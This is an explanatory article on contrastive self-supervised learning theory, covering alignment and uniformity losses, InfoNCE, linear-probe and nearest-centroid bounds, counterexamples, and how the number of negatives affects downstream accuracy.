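# How the alignment of augmented views predicts linear-probe accuracy in self-supervised learning

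## What are positive pairs, alignment and a linear probe?

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. In a common form for images, a program makes two randomly altered copies of each picture, and training adjusts the network until the two copies produce similar outputs. Each output is a list of perhaps two thousand numbers, called a representation of the picture. To test the representations, researchers keep the network fixed and use labelled pictures to train a linear classifier on its outputs.

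The second stage works surprisingly well, given that self-supervised models use no class names in the first. ImageNet contains photographs from 1,000 classes, so random guessing scores 0.1%. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) reported 69.3% for its method, SimCLR, with a standard network, ResNet-50. The same network scores about 76.5% when it learns from labels throughout, and SimCLR matched that with a version four times as wide. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reported 88.4% for a far larger self-supervised model with a more complex training method. In the same comparison, the best model trained on images with accompanying text scored 89.3%.

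### Training on pairs of views

An augmentation is a random alteration of an example. SimCLR crops a random part of the image and resizes it, then distorts the colours and blurs the result. What comes out is a view, and two views drawn independently from the same original form a positive pair. Other kinds of data need other pairs: for text, Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, used neighbouring sentences from books. (Some older theory uses the term for two different examples of the same hidden class, which is a much stronger assumption.)

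Write $\bar x$ for the original example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ for its two views, and $f$ for the encoder, the network that turns a view into a vector. Contrastive methods usually rescale these vectors to length 1, so that every representation is a point on a sphere. The alignment loss is the average squared distance between the two points of a positive pair:

$$L_{\text{align}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|^2$$

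The average is taken over a random original image and two random views of it. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals $2 - 2f(x_1)^\top f(x_2)$. The loss is therefore 0 when the two views of every image map to the same point, which Wang and Isola call perfect alignment. If the representations average to zero over the data, the loss is 2 when two views of one image are no more alike, on average, than views of two random images.

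During training, SimCLR puts a small extra network, the projection head, on top of the encoder and computes the loss on the head's output. Chen and colleagues then discard the head and run the linear probe on the encoder's output, because it scored more than 10 percentage points higher than the head's output. They conjecture that the head, trained to ignore augmentation, also discards useful information such as colour. Theoretical papers mostly use a single $f$ for both the loss and the probe, so their theorems describe a somewhat simpler set-up than the one that produced the published accuracies.

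### InfoNCE and its two parts

An encoder that maps every input to the same point reaches the minimum alignment loss of 0 but keeps no information about the input. This is the extreme case of collapse, and every method needs something besides the alignment loss to prevent it.

The best-known remedy is the InfoNCE loss, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced as the loss of a recognition task. The network sees one view $x$ and has to pick out its partner $x^+$ from a line-up that also holds $M$ negatives, views $x_1^-, \dots, x_M^-$ drawn independently of the pair. The loss is the cross-entropy of that choice, meaning minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right candidate:

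$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{e^{f(x)^\top f(x^+)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)^\top f(x^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{f(x)^\top f(x_i^-)/\tau}}\right]$$

The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. In SimCLR the negatives are the other views in the training batch, so a batch of 8,192 images gives each pair 16,382 negatives. A collapsed encoder gives all $M+1$ candidates the same score, so its loss is $\log(M+1)$, the same as for random guessing and about 9.7 for that batch. Any encoder that does better than guessing has a lower loss, so the constant solution is no longer a minimum.

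The logarithm of a fraction is a difference of two logarithms, and the loss splits accordingly:

$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}}(f) = -\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(e^{f(x)^\top f(x^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{f(x)^\top f(x_i^-)/\tau}\right)\right]$$

By the identity above, the first term equals $L_{\text{align}}/(2\tau) - 1/\tau$, which is the alignment loss up to a scale factor and a constant. The second term falls when a view becomes less similar to the negatives, so minimising it pushes representations apart. The two effects are not yet fully separated, because the positive pair still appears inside the second logarithm.

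Wang and Isola got rid of that remnant by letting the number of negatives grow. After subtracting $\log M$, they proved, the loss converges to

$$\frac{1}{2\tau}L_{\text{align}}(f) - \frac{1}{\tau} + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}\right]$$

and the gap at finite $M$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$. (They write the first part with the inner product; the form here is the same thing for unit vectors.) *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (2026) describes the convergence as a law of large numbers: the average over many random negatives settles down to its expected value. The one positive term in the sum then carries no weight.

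The second part is smallest when the representations cover the sphere evenly, a property Wang and Isola named uniformity. *Shared Gaussianization* (2026) gives a short proof that the even spread is the only minimiser. In its version of the split, the limiting loss exceeds its ideal minimum by $L_{\text{align}}/(2\tau)$ plus a penalty for uneven spread. Both parts are zero only when alignment and uniformity are perfect.

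Wang and Isola point out that an encoder cannot achieve both perfect alignment and perfect uniformity on a finite set of images. Perfect alignment maps all views of an image to one point, and finitely many points cannot fill a sphere evenly. Training therefore trades one against the other. In their experiments, encoders with low values of both losses tended to classify well. This supports using the losses to predict accuracy without labels more than it explains why the prediction should work.

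Other methods keep the alignment part and prevent collapse without negatives. *Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021) computes the correlation of every output coordinate for one view with every output coordinate for the other, and pushes the resulting matrix towards the identity. Ones on the diagonal make the views agree, and zeros elsewhere stop the coordinates from duplicating each other. *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) adds two penalties to the mean squared distance between paired outputs. The first applies when the standard deviation of any coordinate drops below a threshold, and the second applies to the covariances between coordinates.

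These penalties are closely related to uniformity on a sphere. According to *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026), if the representations follow a Gaussian distribution and the batch is very large, the spreading part of InfoNCE favours a "white" covariance matrix, meaning uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance. Both parts of the Barlow Twins loss matter in practice. In a shortened training run, Zbontar and colleagues measured 71.4% accuracy on ImageNet with the full loss, 57.3% with only the diagonal part, and 0.1% with only the off-diagonal part, which is no better than guessing.

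### The linear probe and the nearest centroid

Labels are first used in the second stage. Theorists treat them as latent classes, which structure the data from the start but are hidden during the first stage. *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2019) gave an early formal version, in which each class $c$ has its own probability distribution over inputs. The class "dog", for instance, gives high probability to images that contain dogs. Classes may overlap freely in that paper, but later papers tend to assume that each example has exactly one class. A view has the same class as its original, even when a crop of a dog photograph shows only grass.

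The linear probe goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which proposed it as a tool for studying what the separate layers of a network contribute. It computes one score per class from the representation and picks the highest:

$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_k \,\big(Wf(x)+b\big)_k$$

Only the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are learned from labelled data. The probe can only separate representations with flat boundaries, so high accuracy means that the encoder has already put the classes on different sides of such boundaries. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses a typical procedure. It removes the projection head, feeds in unaltered images, normalises the outputs, and trains the linear classifier for 200 passes over the labelled data. Theorists usually skip this training and define the probe's error as the error of the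 best possible $W$ and $b$.

Even the best linear classifier is awkward to analyse, since nobody knows in advance what it looks like. Many proofs therefore study a simpler one. Let $\mu_k$ be the average representation of class $k$, its centroid. The nearest-centroid classifier assigns an input to the class whose centroid is closest. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$\|f(x)-\mu_k\|^2 = \|f(x)\|^2 - 2\mu_k^\top f(x) + \|\mu_k\|^2$$

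The first term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the choice. Minimizing the rest is equivalent to maximizing $\mu_k^\top f(x) - \tfrac12\|\mu_k\|^2$, which is a linear classifier with $\mu_k$ as row $k$ of $W$ and $b_k = -\tfrac12\|\mu_k\|^2$. *Towards the Generalization of Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Huang, Yi and colleagues, 2021) uses this reformulation. The best linear classifier is at least as accurate as this one, so if a theorem shows that the nearest-centroid classifier errs on at most 5% of inputs, the same bound holds for the best linear classifier.

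A low linear-probe error does not imply a low nearest-centroid error, although the converse holds. Suppose representations are points in a plane. Class A has 90% of its points at (0, 1) and 10% at (10, 1), while class B has 90% at (10, −1) and 10% at (0, −1). The horizontal axis separates the classes perfectly, so a linear probe can reach zero error. But the centroids are (1, 1) and (9, −1), and the smaller group in each class is closer to the other class's centroid, so the nearest-centroid error is 10%. We can therefore infer little about the probe's error from a poor bound on the nearest-centroid error.

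How much is lost depends on the shape of the representation. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, consider two equally common classes and a whitened representation, whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1. In this case, the linear probe that minimises squared error points exactly along the line between the two centroids. Whitening the plane in the example above would remove all of its centroid errors.

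Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025) use a similar classifier in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*. Their mean classifier uses the centroids as rows of $W$ and omits $b$, so it agrees with the nearest-centroid rule when all centroids have the same length. They bound its cross-entropy loss instead of its error rate. The same argument applies because the best linear classifier's cross-entropy is no higher than the mean classifier's.

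Papers also differ in what they classify, which matters when comparing their bounds. Zhang and colleagues classify single views, as do Luthra and colleagues. Huang and colleagues classify the original images, though they compute the centroids from views. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) classifies every view of an image and takes the most frequent answer. If 60% of the crops of each image are classified correctly, the single-view error is 40% and the error after the vote is zero. The usual benchmark classifies unaltered images, so it is closest to the version of Huang and colleagues.

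### The whole distribution and the training set

All the expectations above are population-level, meaning they average over every image the data source could produce and every augmentation of it, whereas training uses a sample. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives both versions of InfoNCE, which differ only in that the sample version replaces the expectation with an average over $m$ observed pairs, each with its own negatives.

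The difference matters a lot for explaining class structure. HaoChen and colleagues stress that two photographs in a training set almost never produce exactly the same view, so the positive pairs in the sample link each image only to itself. If the encoder could be any function, swapping the positions of a cat photograph and a lorry photograph on the sphere, along with their views, would change neither alignment nor uniformity on the training set. The losses on the sample would therefore not make photographs of dogs cluster together.

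The full distribution contains far more images, including many near-duplicates. Most pairs of images still share no view, but many do. HaoChen and colleagues give the example of two very different French bulldogs linked by a sequence of intermediate bulldogs, each a close neighbour of the next. Their proof turns such chains into a graph. Most of the intermediate images will be missing from any actual training set, but they exist in the distribution, so alignment over the distribution can constrain how images of one class relate to each other. Theorists therefore start with the full distribution and ask separately how well a network trained on a finite sample approximates the population result.

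Even at the population level, we need an argument for why agreement between two views of one image should help identify other images of the same class. InfoNCE treats views of two different dogs as negatives, just as it does views of a dog and a lorry. With $K$ equally common classes, roughly one negative in $K$ belongs to the same class as the view it is contrasted with. Two views of one photograph also share much besides the class. Luthra and colleagues list style, background and accidental regularities, and an encoder could use any of these to make the views agree.

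## Why is good alignment not enough by itself?

An encoder that maps every image to the same point is perfectly aligned, but a linear classifier on top of it has to give every image the same class. With $K$ equally common classes, the classifier's accuracy is $1/K$.

Training can reach near-perfect alignment by collapsing, which means that the network gives every image nearly the same output. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, studied SimSiam, a method that doesn't use negatives. Its loss is a rescaled alignment loss, except that one of the two outputs first passes through a small prediction network. SimSiam avoids collapse with a stop-gradient, which treats one output as a fixed target and adjusts the network only through the other. When Chen and He removed the stop-gradient and changed nothing else, the loss quickly fell to its minimum and accuracy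 on ImageNet dropped from 67.7% to 0.1%, which is chance. They also checked that the outputs no longer varied between images, because a training run that diverges can score 0.1% too.

Improving alignment alone can lower accuracy well before full collapse. Wang and Isola trained an encoder on STL-10, a small ten-class image dataset, with a badly chosen temperature, then continued training it with other losses. When they minimised only the alignment loss, alignment improved but accuracy fell. Accuracy also fell when they minimised only the uniformity loss, and it rose only when they improved both properties.

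### Perfect alignment and uniformity at chance accuracy

Alignment plus some protection against collapse is not enough, as a counterexample by Zhang and colleagues (their Proposition 6) shows. (An earlier version is in Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), *Chaos is a Ladder*.) In the counterexample, $N$ images come from $K$ equally common classes, and the encoder sends all views of each image to a single random point on the sphere, chosen for that image without regard to its class. Alignment is perfect, and with many images the points cover the sphere evenly, so the InfoNCE loss is at its minimum. But the accuracy of any classifier on these representations is at most $1/K + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ approaches 0 as $N$ grows.

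The proof uses the law of large numbers. Because the images' positions don't depend on their classes, any region of the sphere contains about equally many images of each class. Whichever class a classifier assigns to the region, only about $1/K$ of the images there belong to it.

This short argument leaves something out: the probe learns its regions from labelled points, and in enough dimensions a linear classifier can fit even random labels. The number of images therefore has to be large compared with the dimension. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, make this precise for two equally common classes and $N$ equally likely images that never share a view. For every encoder with $d$ outputs, they prove, there is another whose contrastive loss is no higher and whose best linear probe has an error of at least

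$$\frac12 - O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d\log N}{N}}\right)$$

With 128 dimensions and a million images, the square root is about 0.04, so the error is close to one half unless the unspecified constant is large. The proof extends the swap of the cat and lorry photographs by shuffling the positions of all the images, which destroys the connection between position and class without making the loss worse.

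Both results assume that the encoder can be any function. Even then, it can map all views of each image to an arbitrary point only if no two images share a view, which Zhang and colleagues ensure by making the augmentation very weak. If two dog photographs can produce the same crop, an encoder with perfect alignment must map both photographs to the same point, because any function gives that crop a single output. Shared views like this link images of a class, and without them nothing in the loss brings the class together.

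The problem can arise even when the augmentation changes only what is irrelevant to the label. In an example by Saunshi and colleagues, each input is a list of $+1$s and $-1$s, and the label depends only on the first few entries. The augmentation keeps those entries fixed and multiplies all the others by a random factor between 0 and 1. This doesn't change their signs, so every view still identifies its original. They give two encoders with the same minimum loss, 4.939, but one has a probe accuracy of 100% and the other 50%. More data wouldn't help, because the example already covers the whole distribution of inputs.

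However, training doesn't necessarily find a bad minimum just because one exists. When Saunshi and colleagues allowed only linear encoders, which cannot place inputs arbitrarily, accuracy was 99.5% despite a higher loss of 5.134. The counterexamples show that a low loss alone doesn't guarantee high accuracy, but they are much weaker evidence about how any particular network will perform.

### A worked example with two bits

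Linking the images of a class is still not enough. Suppose each image has a class bit $Y$ and a style bit $S$, say a cat or a dog on a light or a dark background. The two bits are independent, and each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A view is a pair $(A, B)$, where $A$ is $Y$ with its sign flipped with probability $p$, and $B$ is $S$ with its sign flipped with probability $q$. The flips are independent of each other and are drawn again for every view. Any image can produce any of the four possible views, so images of the same class share all four, and the construction in Proposition 6 is impossible.

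Let $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.05$. Two views of an image show the same $A$ if both flips happen or neither does, which has probability $0.1^2 + 0.9^2 = 0.82$. They differ with probability 0.18, so the correlation of $A$ across views is $0.82 - 0.18 = 0.64$, or $(1-2p)^2$ in general. The correlation of the style bit $B$ is $(1-2q)^2 = 0.81$, so $B$ is more stable across views than $A$.

Now consider a one-dimensional whitened representation, a single number with mean 0 and variance 1. Every such function of a view has the form

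$$f = aA + bB + cAB, \qquad a^2+b^2+c^2 = 1$$

and because $A$, $B$ and $AB$ are uncorrelated, within a view and across the two views, its alignment loss is

$$L_{\text{align}}(f) = 2 - 2\left(0.64\,a^2 + 0.81\,b^2 + 0.52\,c^2\right)$$

The loss is lowest when all the weight is on the largest coefficient, so the best representation is $B$ (or $-B$, which is equivalent). But $B$ is independent of the class. Here are four of the possible representations:

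| Representation | Alignment loss | Best linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $B$ | 0.38 | 50% |
| $(2B+A)/\sqrt5$ | 0.45 | 70% |
| $A$ | 0.72 | 90% |
| $AB$ | 0.96 | 50% |

Among the first three, accuracy falls as alignment improves. This happens because one dimension can hold only one of the two bits, and minimising the loss makes it encode style. Collapse is not the cause, since whitening already rules it out here.

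With two dimensions, the best whitened representation keeps both $A$ and $B$, at a total loss of $0.72 + 0.38 = 1.10$. The probe then reaches 90% accuracy, the highest possible from a single view. Rotating the two coordinates changes neither the loss nor the accuracy, because a linear probe can undo a rotation. Luthra and colleagues prove more generally that, for this objective, the best $r$-dimensional representation keeps the $r$ uncorrelated functions of a view that are most stable from one view to the other.

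Real encoders have far more than two dimensions, but images also have far more than one style feature, and combinations of features take up dimensions too. Suppose there are several independent style bits, all with $q = 0.05$. Whether two of them agree is also a function of the view, with a correlation across views of $0.81^2 \approx 0.656$, slightly above the class bit's 0.64. With 64 style bits, the 64 single bits and 2,016 pairs give 2,080 functions that are more correlated across views than the class bit. A standard ResNet-50 representation has only 2,048 dimensions, so the optimal whitened representation would contain nothing about the class. Real photographs don't have 64 independent style bits, but the example shows that even a representation with thousands of dimensions can run out of room.

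Changing the augmentation can also fix the two-bit example. If it flips the style bit with probability 0.2, the correlation of $B$ falls to 0.36. A one-dimensional representation then keeps $A$ and reaches 90%, although nothing about the class bit has changed. SimCLR's colour distortion has a similar effect. Two crops of one photograph usually share its colours as well as its object. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) reports that representations are significantly worse without the distortion.

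Chen, Luo and Li also tested this competition directly. In one of their datasets, each photograph has extra channels that encode a random integer, which is the same in both views. They found that a few bits of easily learned shared information can suppress or completely prevent learning of other features. They trained ordinary deep networks with a contrastive loss, so the effect isn't limited to whitening or one-dimensional representations.

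*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves that an encoder can minimise the InfoNCE loss and still suppress a feature, meaning that the representations have the same distribution on the sphere whatever value the feature takes. In the two-bit example, the representation $B$ suppresses the class in this sense.

### Class content lost in the views or in the representation

Accuracy can also be 50% because the views themselves contain no information about the class. This happens when $p = 0.5$, which makes $A$ a fair coin flip. No encoder can then do better than chance, however many dimensions it has. The best one-dimensional representation is still $B$, with the same alignment loss of 0.38 and accuracy of 50% as before, so we cannot tell from these two numbers whether the class information was lost in the views or in the representation.

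The two cases differ in the best prediction of the label from a view. For $p = 0.1$, it is $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{view}] = 0.8A$, because $A$ equals $Y$ nine times out of ten. Its mean square is 0.64, compared with 1 if every view determined the label. The missing 0.36 is class content lost in the views. Luthra and colleagues define the captured posterior energy as the part of the remaining 0.64 that is a linear function of the representation. It is 0.64 for the two-dimensional representation and 0 for $B$ alone, so $B$ loses all the class content that remained in the views. For $p = 0.5$, the best prediction is 0 for every view, so the views contain no class content to capture.

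This distinction matters because adding dimensions can recover content lost in the representation, but only a different augmentation can restore content that the views never contained. Whether an augmentation removes useful content depends on the labels. Luthra and colleagues give the example of face images with altered colours, where a representation might preserve whether a person is smiling but lose their hair colour.

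Combining several views of the same image can make up for a partial loss of information in each view. If the representation keeps $A$, a majority vote over three views raises accuracy from 90% to 97.2%, because the flips are independent. Adding views doesn't help if the representation keeps only $B$, or if $p = 0.5$.

Some of the information that a linear probe cannot recover may still be in the representation. The representation $(2B+A)/\sqrt5$ takes four different values, one for each combination of the bits, so a nonlinear classifier could recover $A$ exactly and reach 90% accuracy. But the two values of $A$ alternate along the line, so a linear probe, which applies a single threshold, reaches only 70%. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as suppressed if the best linear prediction of it from the representation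 has a mean squared error above 0. By this definition $A$ is suppressed, with an error of 0.8, where 1 would mean that linear prediction is useless.

### Why stronger augmentation is not always better

For a probe to succeed, the views must thus link images of the same class and retain class content, and the representation must have enough capacity to encode that content. The first two requirements often conflict, because heavier augmentation makes all images look more alike, including images from different classes.

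Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the conflict on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, using random crops as the only augmentation. As a stand-in for shared views, they counted two images as linked if some of their views were close together in the representation of an already trained network. When every crop covered at least 99% of the image, most images had no links and probe accuracy was 25%. This is well above the 10% that Proposition 6 would give, presumably because a real network doesn't scatter images at random. When crops covered from 8% to 100% of the image, accuracy rose to 75%, and 96.4% of the links joined images of the same class. When crops covered only 1% to 3%, there were many links, but 87.6% of them joined images of different classes, and accuracy fell to 29%.

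## What follows if paired examples come from the same hidden class?

In the two-bit example, the best one-number representation kept the background and lost the class, because two views of one photograph usually share a background. If the two views instead come from different photographs, chosen independently from the same class, their style bits are unrelated. The correlation of $B$ across the pair then falls from 0.81 to 0, and its alignment loss rises from 0.38 to 2, while the correlation of $A$ stays at 0.64. The best representation is now $A$, with 90% accuracy, because the two views have only their class in common and an encoder can align them only by representing it.

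*A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, bases its theory on pairs from the same hidden class. Its central proof is only a few lines long, and much of the later work is an attempt to fix one of its steps.

### The latent-class model

Each latent class $c$ has a distribution over inputs, $\mathcal{D}_c$, and a frequency $\rho(c)$ in the unlabelled data. To produce a training example, we draw a class $c^+$ from $\rho$ and then two inputs, $x$ and $x^+$, independently from $\mathcal{D}_{c^+}$. We also draw a second class $c^-$ from $\rho$ and one negative $x^-$ from $\mathcal{D}_{c^-}$. The inputs $x$ and $x^+$ are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know their class, knowing $x$ gives us no more information about $x^+$.

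With one negative, the contrastive loss is

$$L_{un}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(f(x)^\top (f(x^+) - f(x^-))\big)\right]$$

where $\ell(v)$ is either the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-v)$ or the logistic loss $\log_2(1+e^{-v})$. The logistic version is InfoNCE with one negative and a temperature of 1, measured in bits. Both functions are convex and equal 1 at $v=0$.

The later task is to tell two different classes apart, with inputs drawn from the same distributions $\mathcal{D}_c$ as the unlabelled data. $L_{sup}(f)$ is the loss of the best linear classifier, averaged over such tasks, and $L^\mu_{sup}(f)$ is the loss of the mean classifier, which uses the class means $\mu_c$ as its weights. Every misclassified input has a loss of at least 1, so both losses are upper bounds on the error rate.

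### From the contrastive loss to the classifier's loss

Fix $x$ and the two classes. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Averaging over $x^+$ and $x^-$ therefore gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x^+,x^-}\left[\ell\big(f(x)^\top (f(x^+)-f(x^-))\big)\right] \ge \ell\big(f(x)^\top(\mu_{c^+}-\mu_{c^-})\big)$$

The left side effectively uses one random dog photograph and one random lorry photograph as a classifier, while the right side uses the averages of all dogs and all lorries. Replacing random examples with their means cannot raise the loss. This step requires conditional independence, because for a fixed $x$, the average of $f(x^+)$ is the class mean only if $x^+$ depends on $x$ through the class alone.

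Next, average over $x$ and the classes. Let $\tau$ be the probability that $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the same class, an event called class collision. (For the temperature of InfoNCE, write $T$ from here on.) In a collision the two means cancel, and the loss is $\ell(0)=1$. Otherwise, the right side is the mean classifier's loss on a two-class task. Hence

$$L_{un}(f) \ge (1-\tau)\,L^\mu_{sup}(f) + \tau$$

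The best linear classifier does at least as well as the mean classifier, so rearranging gives Lemma 4.3 of the paper, extended by one inequality:

$$L_{sup}(f) \le L^\mu_{sup}(f) \le \frac{L_{un}(f)-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

With 100 equally common classes, $\tau$ is 0.01, so a contrastive loss of 0.2 guarantees an average error of at most 19.2% on two-class tasks. These tasks are much easier than choosing among all 100 classes. Arora and colleagues trained an encoder on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, and used the labels to draw the pairs as the model requires. A linear probe reached an average accuracy of 93.2% on two-class tasks and 36.9% on the full 100-class task.

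The proof also suggests using the average of several positives and the average of several negatives in the loss. These averages vary less than single examples, so applying Jensen's inequality loosens the bound less. When Arora and colleagues increased the number of examples in each average from 2 to 10, two-class accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 88.1% to 89.7%.

### The cost of class collision

The bound is only useful if training can bring $L_{un}$ close to $\tau$. Separating out the collisions gives

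$$L_{un}(f) = \tau L^{=}_{un}(f) + (1-\tau)L^{\neq}_{un}(f)$$

where $L^{=}_{un}$ is the loss when the negative comes from the same class as the pair, and $L^{\neq}_{un}$ is the loss when it doesn't. By Jensen's inequality again, no encoder can bring $L^{=}_{un}$ below 1. Arora and colleagues bound the excess over 1 by a constant times the intraclass deviation

$$s(f) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\sqrt{\|\Sigma(f,c)\|_2}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_c}\|f(x)\|\right]$$

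Here $\Sigma(f,c)$ is the covariance matrix of the representations of class $c$, and $\|\Sigma(f,c)\|_2$ is their variance in the direction where they vary most. (The outer average weights each class by the square of its frequency.) If $\hat f$ is the encoder with the lowest population loss among those allowed, then for every allowed encoder $f$

$$L_{sup}(\hat f) \le L^{\neq}_{un}(f) + c'\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\,s(f)$$

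with $c'$ a constant. For $K$ equally common classes, $\tau/(1-\tau)$ is $1/(K-1)$, so the penalty for spread becomes small when there are many classes. Training on a finite sample adds another term, which vanishes as the sample grows.

In general, $\hat f$ is not guaranteed to classify nearly as well as the best encoder allowed. Arora and colleagues show this with small examples in the plane, and the following example is similar. Suppose there are two equally common classes and two allowed encoders. The good encoder sends inputs of class 1 to (1, 2) or (1, −2), and inputs of class 2 to (−1, 2) or (−1, −2), with equal probability. The first coordinate separates the classes perfectly, and the mean classifier has a hinge loss of 0. The other encoder sends every input to (0, 0). The contrastive hinge loss is 2.25 for the good encoder and 1 for the collapsed one, so minimizing this loss gives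 the collapsed encoder.

The contrastive loss depends on the inner products of whole vectors, so the second coordinate affects it even though a linear probe can give that coordinate zero weight. A third encoder that sent the classes to (1, 0) and (−1, 0) would have a loss of 0.5, the lowest possible, so this failure occurs only when the choice of encoders is limited. The counterexamples in the previous section instead needed an encoder that could put each image anywhere.

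### Do more negatives help or hurt?

With $M$ negatives and $K$ equally common classes, the probability of at least one collision is

$$\tau_M = 1-\left(1-\tfrac1K\right)^M$$

With ten equally common classes and 32 negatives, the chance that at least one negative shares the anchor's class is about 97%. With ImageNet's classes and SimCLR's 16,382 negatives, it falls short of 1 by less than one part in ten million. Arora and colleagues' bound for $M$ negatives multiplies $s(f)$ by roughly $M/K$ when $M$ is much smaller than $K$. They warned that too many negatives can hurt, and in their experiments, adding negatives stopped helping after a point.

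This conflicted with results on augmented images. Nozawa and Sato (2021), in *Understanding Negative Samples in Instance Discriminative Self-supervised Representation Learning*, trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and found that probe accuracy rose from 82.0% with 31 negatives to 87.7% with 511, even though nearly every set of 31 already contained a collision, meaning a negative from the same class as the anchor.

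They proposed that more negatives help because they cover more classes. A classifier over all $K$ classes has to distinguish the right class from every other, so a useful line-up contains all of them. The probability $v_{M+1}$ that $M+1$ random classes include all $K$ comes from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random coupons complete a set. Their bound is

$$L^\mu_{sup}(f) \le \frac{1}{v_{M+1}}\Big(2L_{\text{InfoNCE}}(f) - \mathbb{E}\log(1+\text{Col}) - 2d(f)\Big)$$

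where Col is the number of negatives from the anchor's own class. It applies to two views of one image, and the term $d(f)$ is the price for that. Expanding their definition shows that, at a temperature of 1, $-d(f)$ is the average squared distance between an image's mean representation and its class mean.

The bound is too loose to explain the accuracy, although it doesn't grow rapidly with $M$. With the values that Nozawa and Sato measured for 511 negatives on CIFAR-10, the upper bound on the mean classifier's loss is about 7.7. The actual loss was about 1.8, and guessing among the ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. On CIFAR-100 with 127 negatives, $v_{M+1}$ is practically 0 and the bound is useless, yet accuracy was only 1.5 percentage points lower than with 1,023 negatives.

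*Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning* (Ash, Goel and colleagues, 2021) combines coverage and collisions in one bound for the latent-class model. The bound's leading coefficient falls until the number of negatives $M$ is about the number of classes $K$, then rises, which suggests setting $M$ close to $K$. The trend is more informative than the coefficient's value, since even the lowest value for 100 classes is about 56.

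They also construct an example where both effects occur. One encoder merges the classes in pairs, while another separates all classes but leaves some spread within each. With few negatives, the merging encoder has the lower loss because the negatives rarely include an example from the class merged with the input's own. With more negatives, the separating encoder has the lower loss. With very many, collisions are nearly certain and the loss penalises the spread within classes, so the merging encoder has the lower loss again.

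Most experiments can't test this, because SimCLR takes its negatives from the batch, so the number of negatives, $M$, increases with batch size. Ash and colleagues varied the two separately. On sentences from Wikipedia, with the article as the class, accuracy rose with $M$ and then slowly fell, and the best $M$ was larger when there were more articles. Removing same-class negatives improved accuracy, by 1.5% for 200 articles and 1,000 negatives. The pattern didn't appear on images. With augmented views, accuracy tended to keep rising with $M$ and with batch size. With real same-class pairs, accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, hardly depended on either.

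*Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt in Contrastive Learning?* (Awasthi, Dikkala and Kamath, 2022) proves that, for same-class pairs, the representation minimising the population loss doesn't get worse downstream as the number of negatives $M$ increases. This is compatible with the example of Ash and colleagues, which allows only two encoders. An encoder that put each class at its own point would have a lower loss than either of them for every $M$. I therefore think collisions do harm because the available encoders can't remove the spread within classes, rather than because of the number of negatives itself.

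### Negatives as a random sample of the classes

The bounds above treat collisions, or same-class negatives, as errors. Zhang and colleagues observe that the denominator of the classifier's cross-entropy contains every class, including the correct one. Same-class negatives therefore belong in the contrastive loss's denominator too, in proportion to how common the class is.

Their argument first puts the two losses on the same scale by replacing the sums in the denominators with averages, which changes each loss only by a constant. Mark these versions with a bar, and leave the positive out of the denominator of the contrastive loss. Under conditional independence, the positive parts of the two losses are equal, because the average of $f(x)^\top f(x^+)$ over same-class partners is $f(x)^\top\mu_y$, where $y$ is the class of $x$. Jensen's inequality then replaces each negative by the mean of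 its class $y_i$:

$$\mathbb{E}\log\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M e^{f(x)^\top f(x_i^-)} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\log\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M e^{f(x)^\top\mu_{y_i}}$$

The average on the right runs over $M$ randomly drawn classes. It is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning an estimate from random draws, of the average over all $K$ classes in the mean classifier's loss. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error is at most $e/\sqrt M$, so

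$$\bar L_{\text{mean}}(f) \le \bar L_{\text{contr}}(f) + \frac{e}{\sqrt M}$$

Every negative now improves the estimate, and for SimCLR's 16,382 negatives the extra term is only 0.02.

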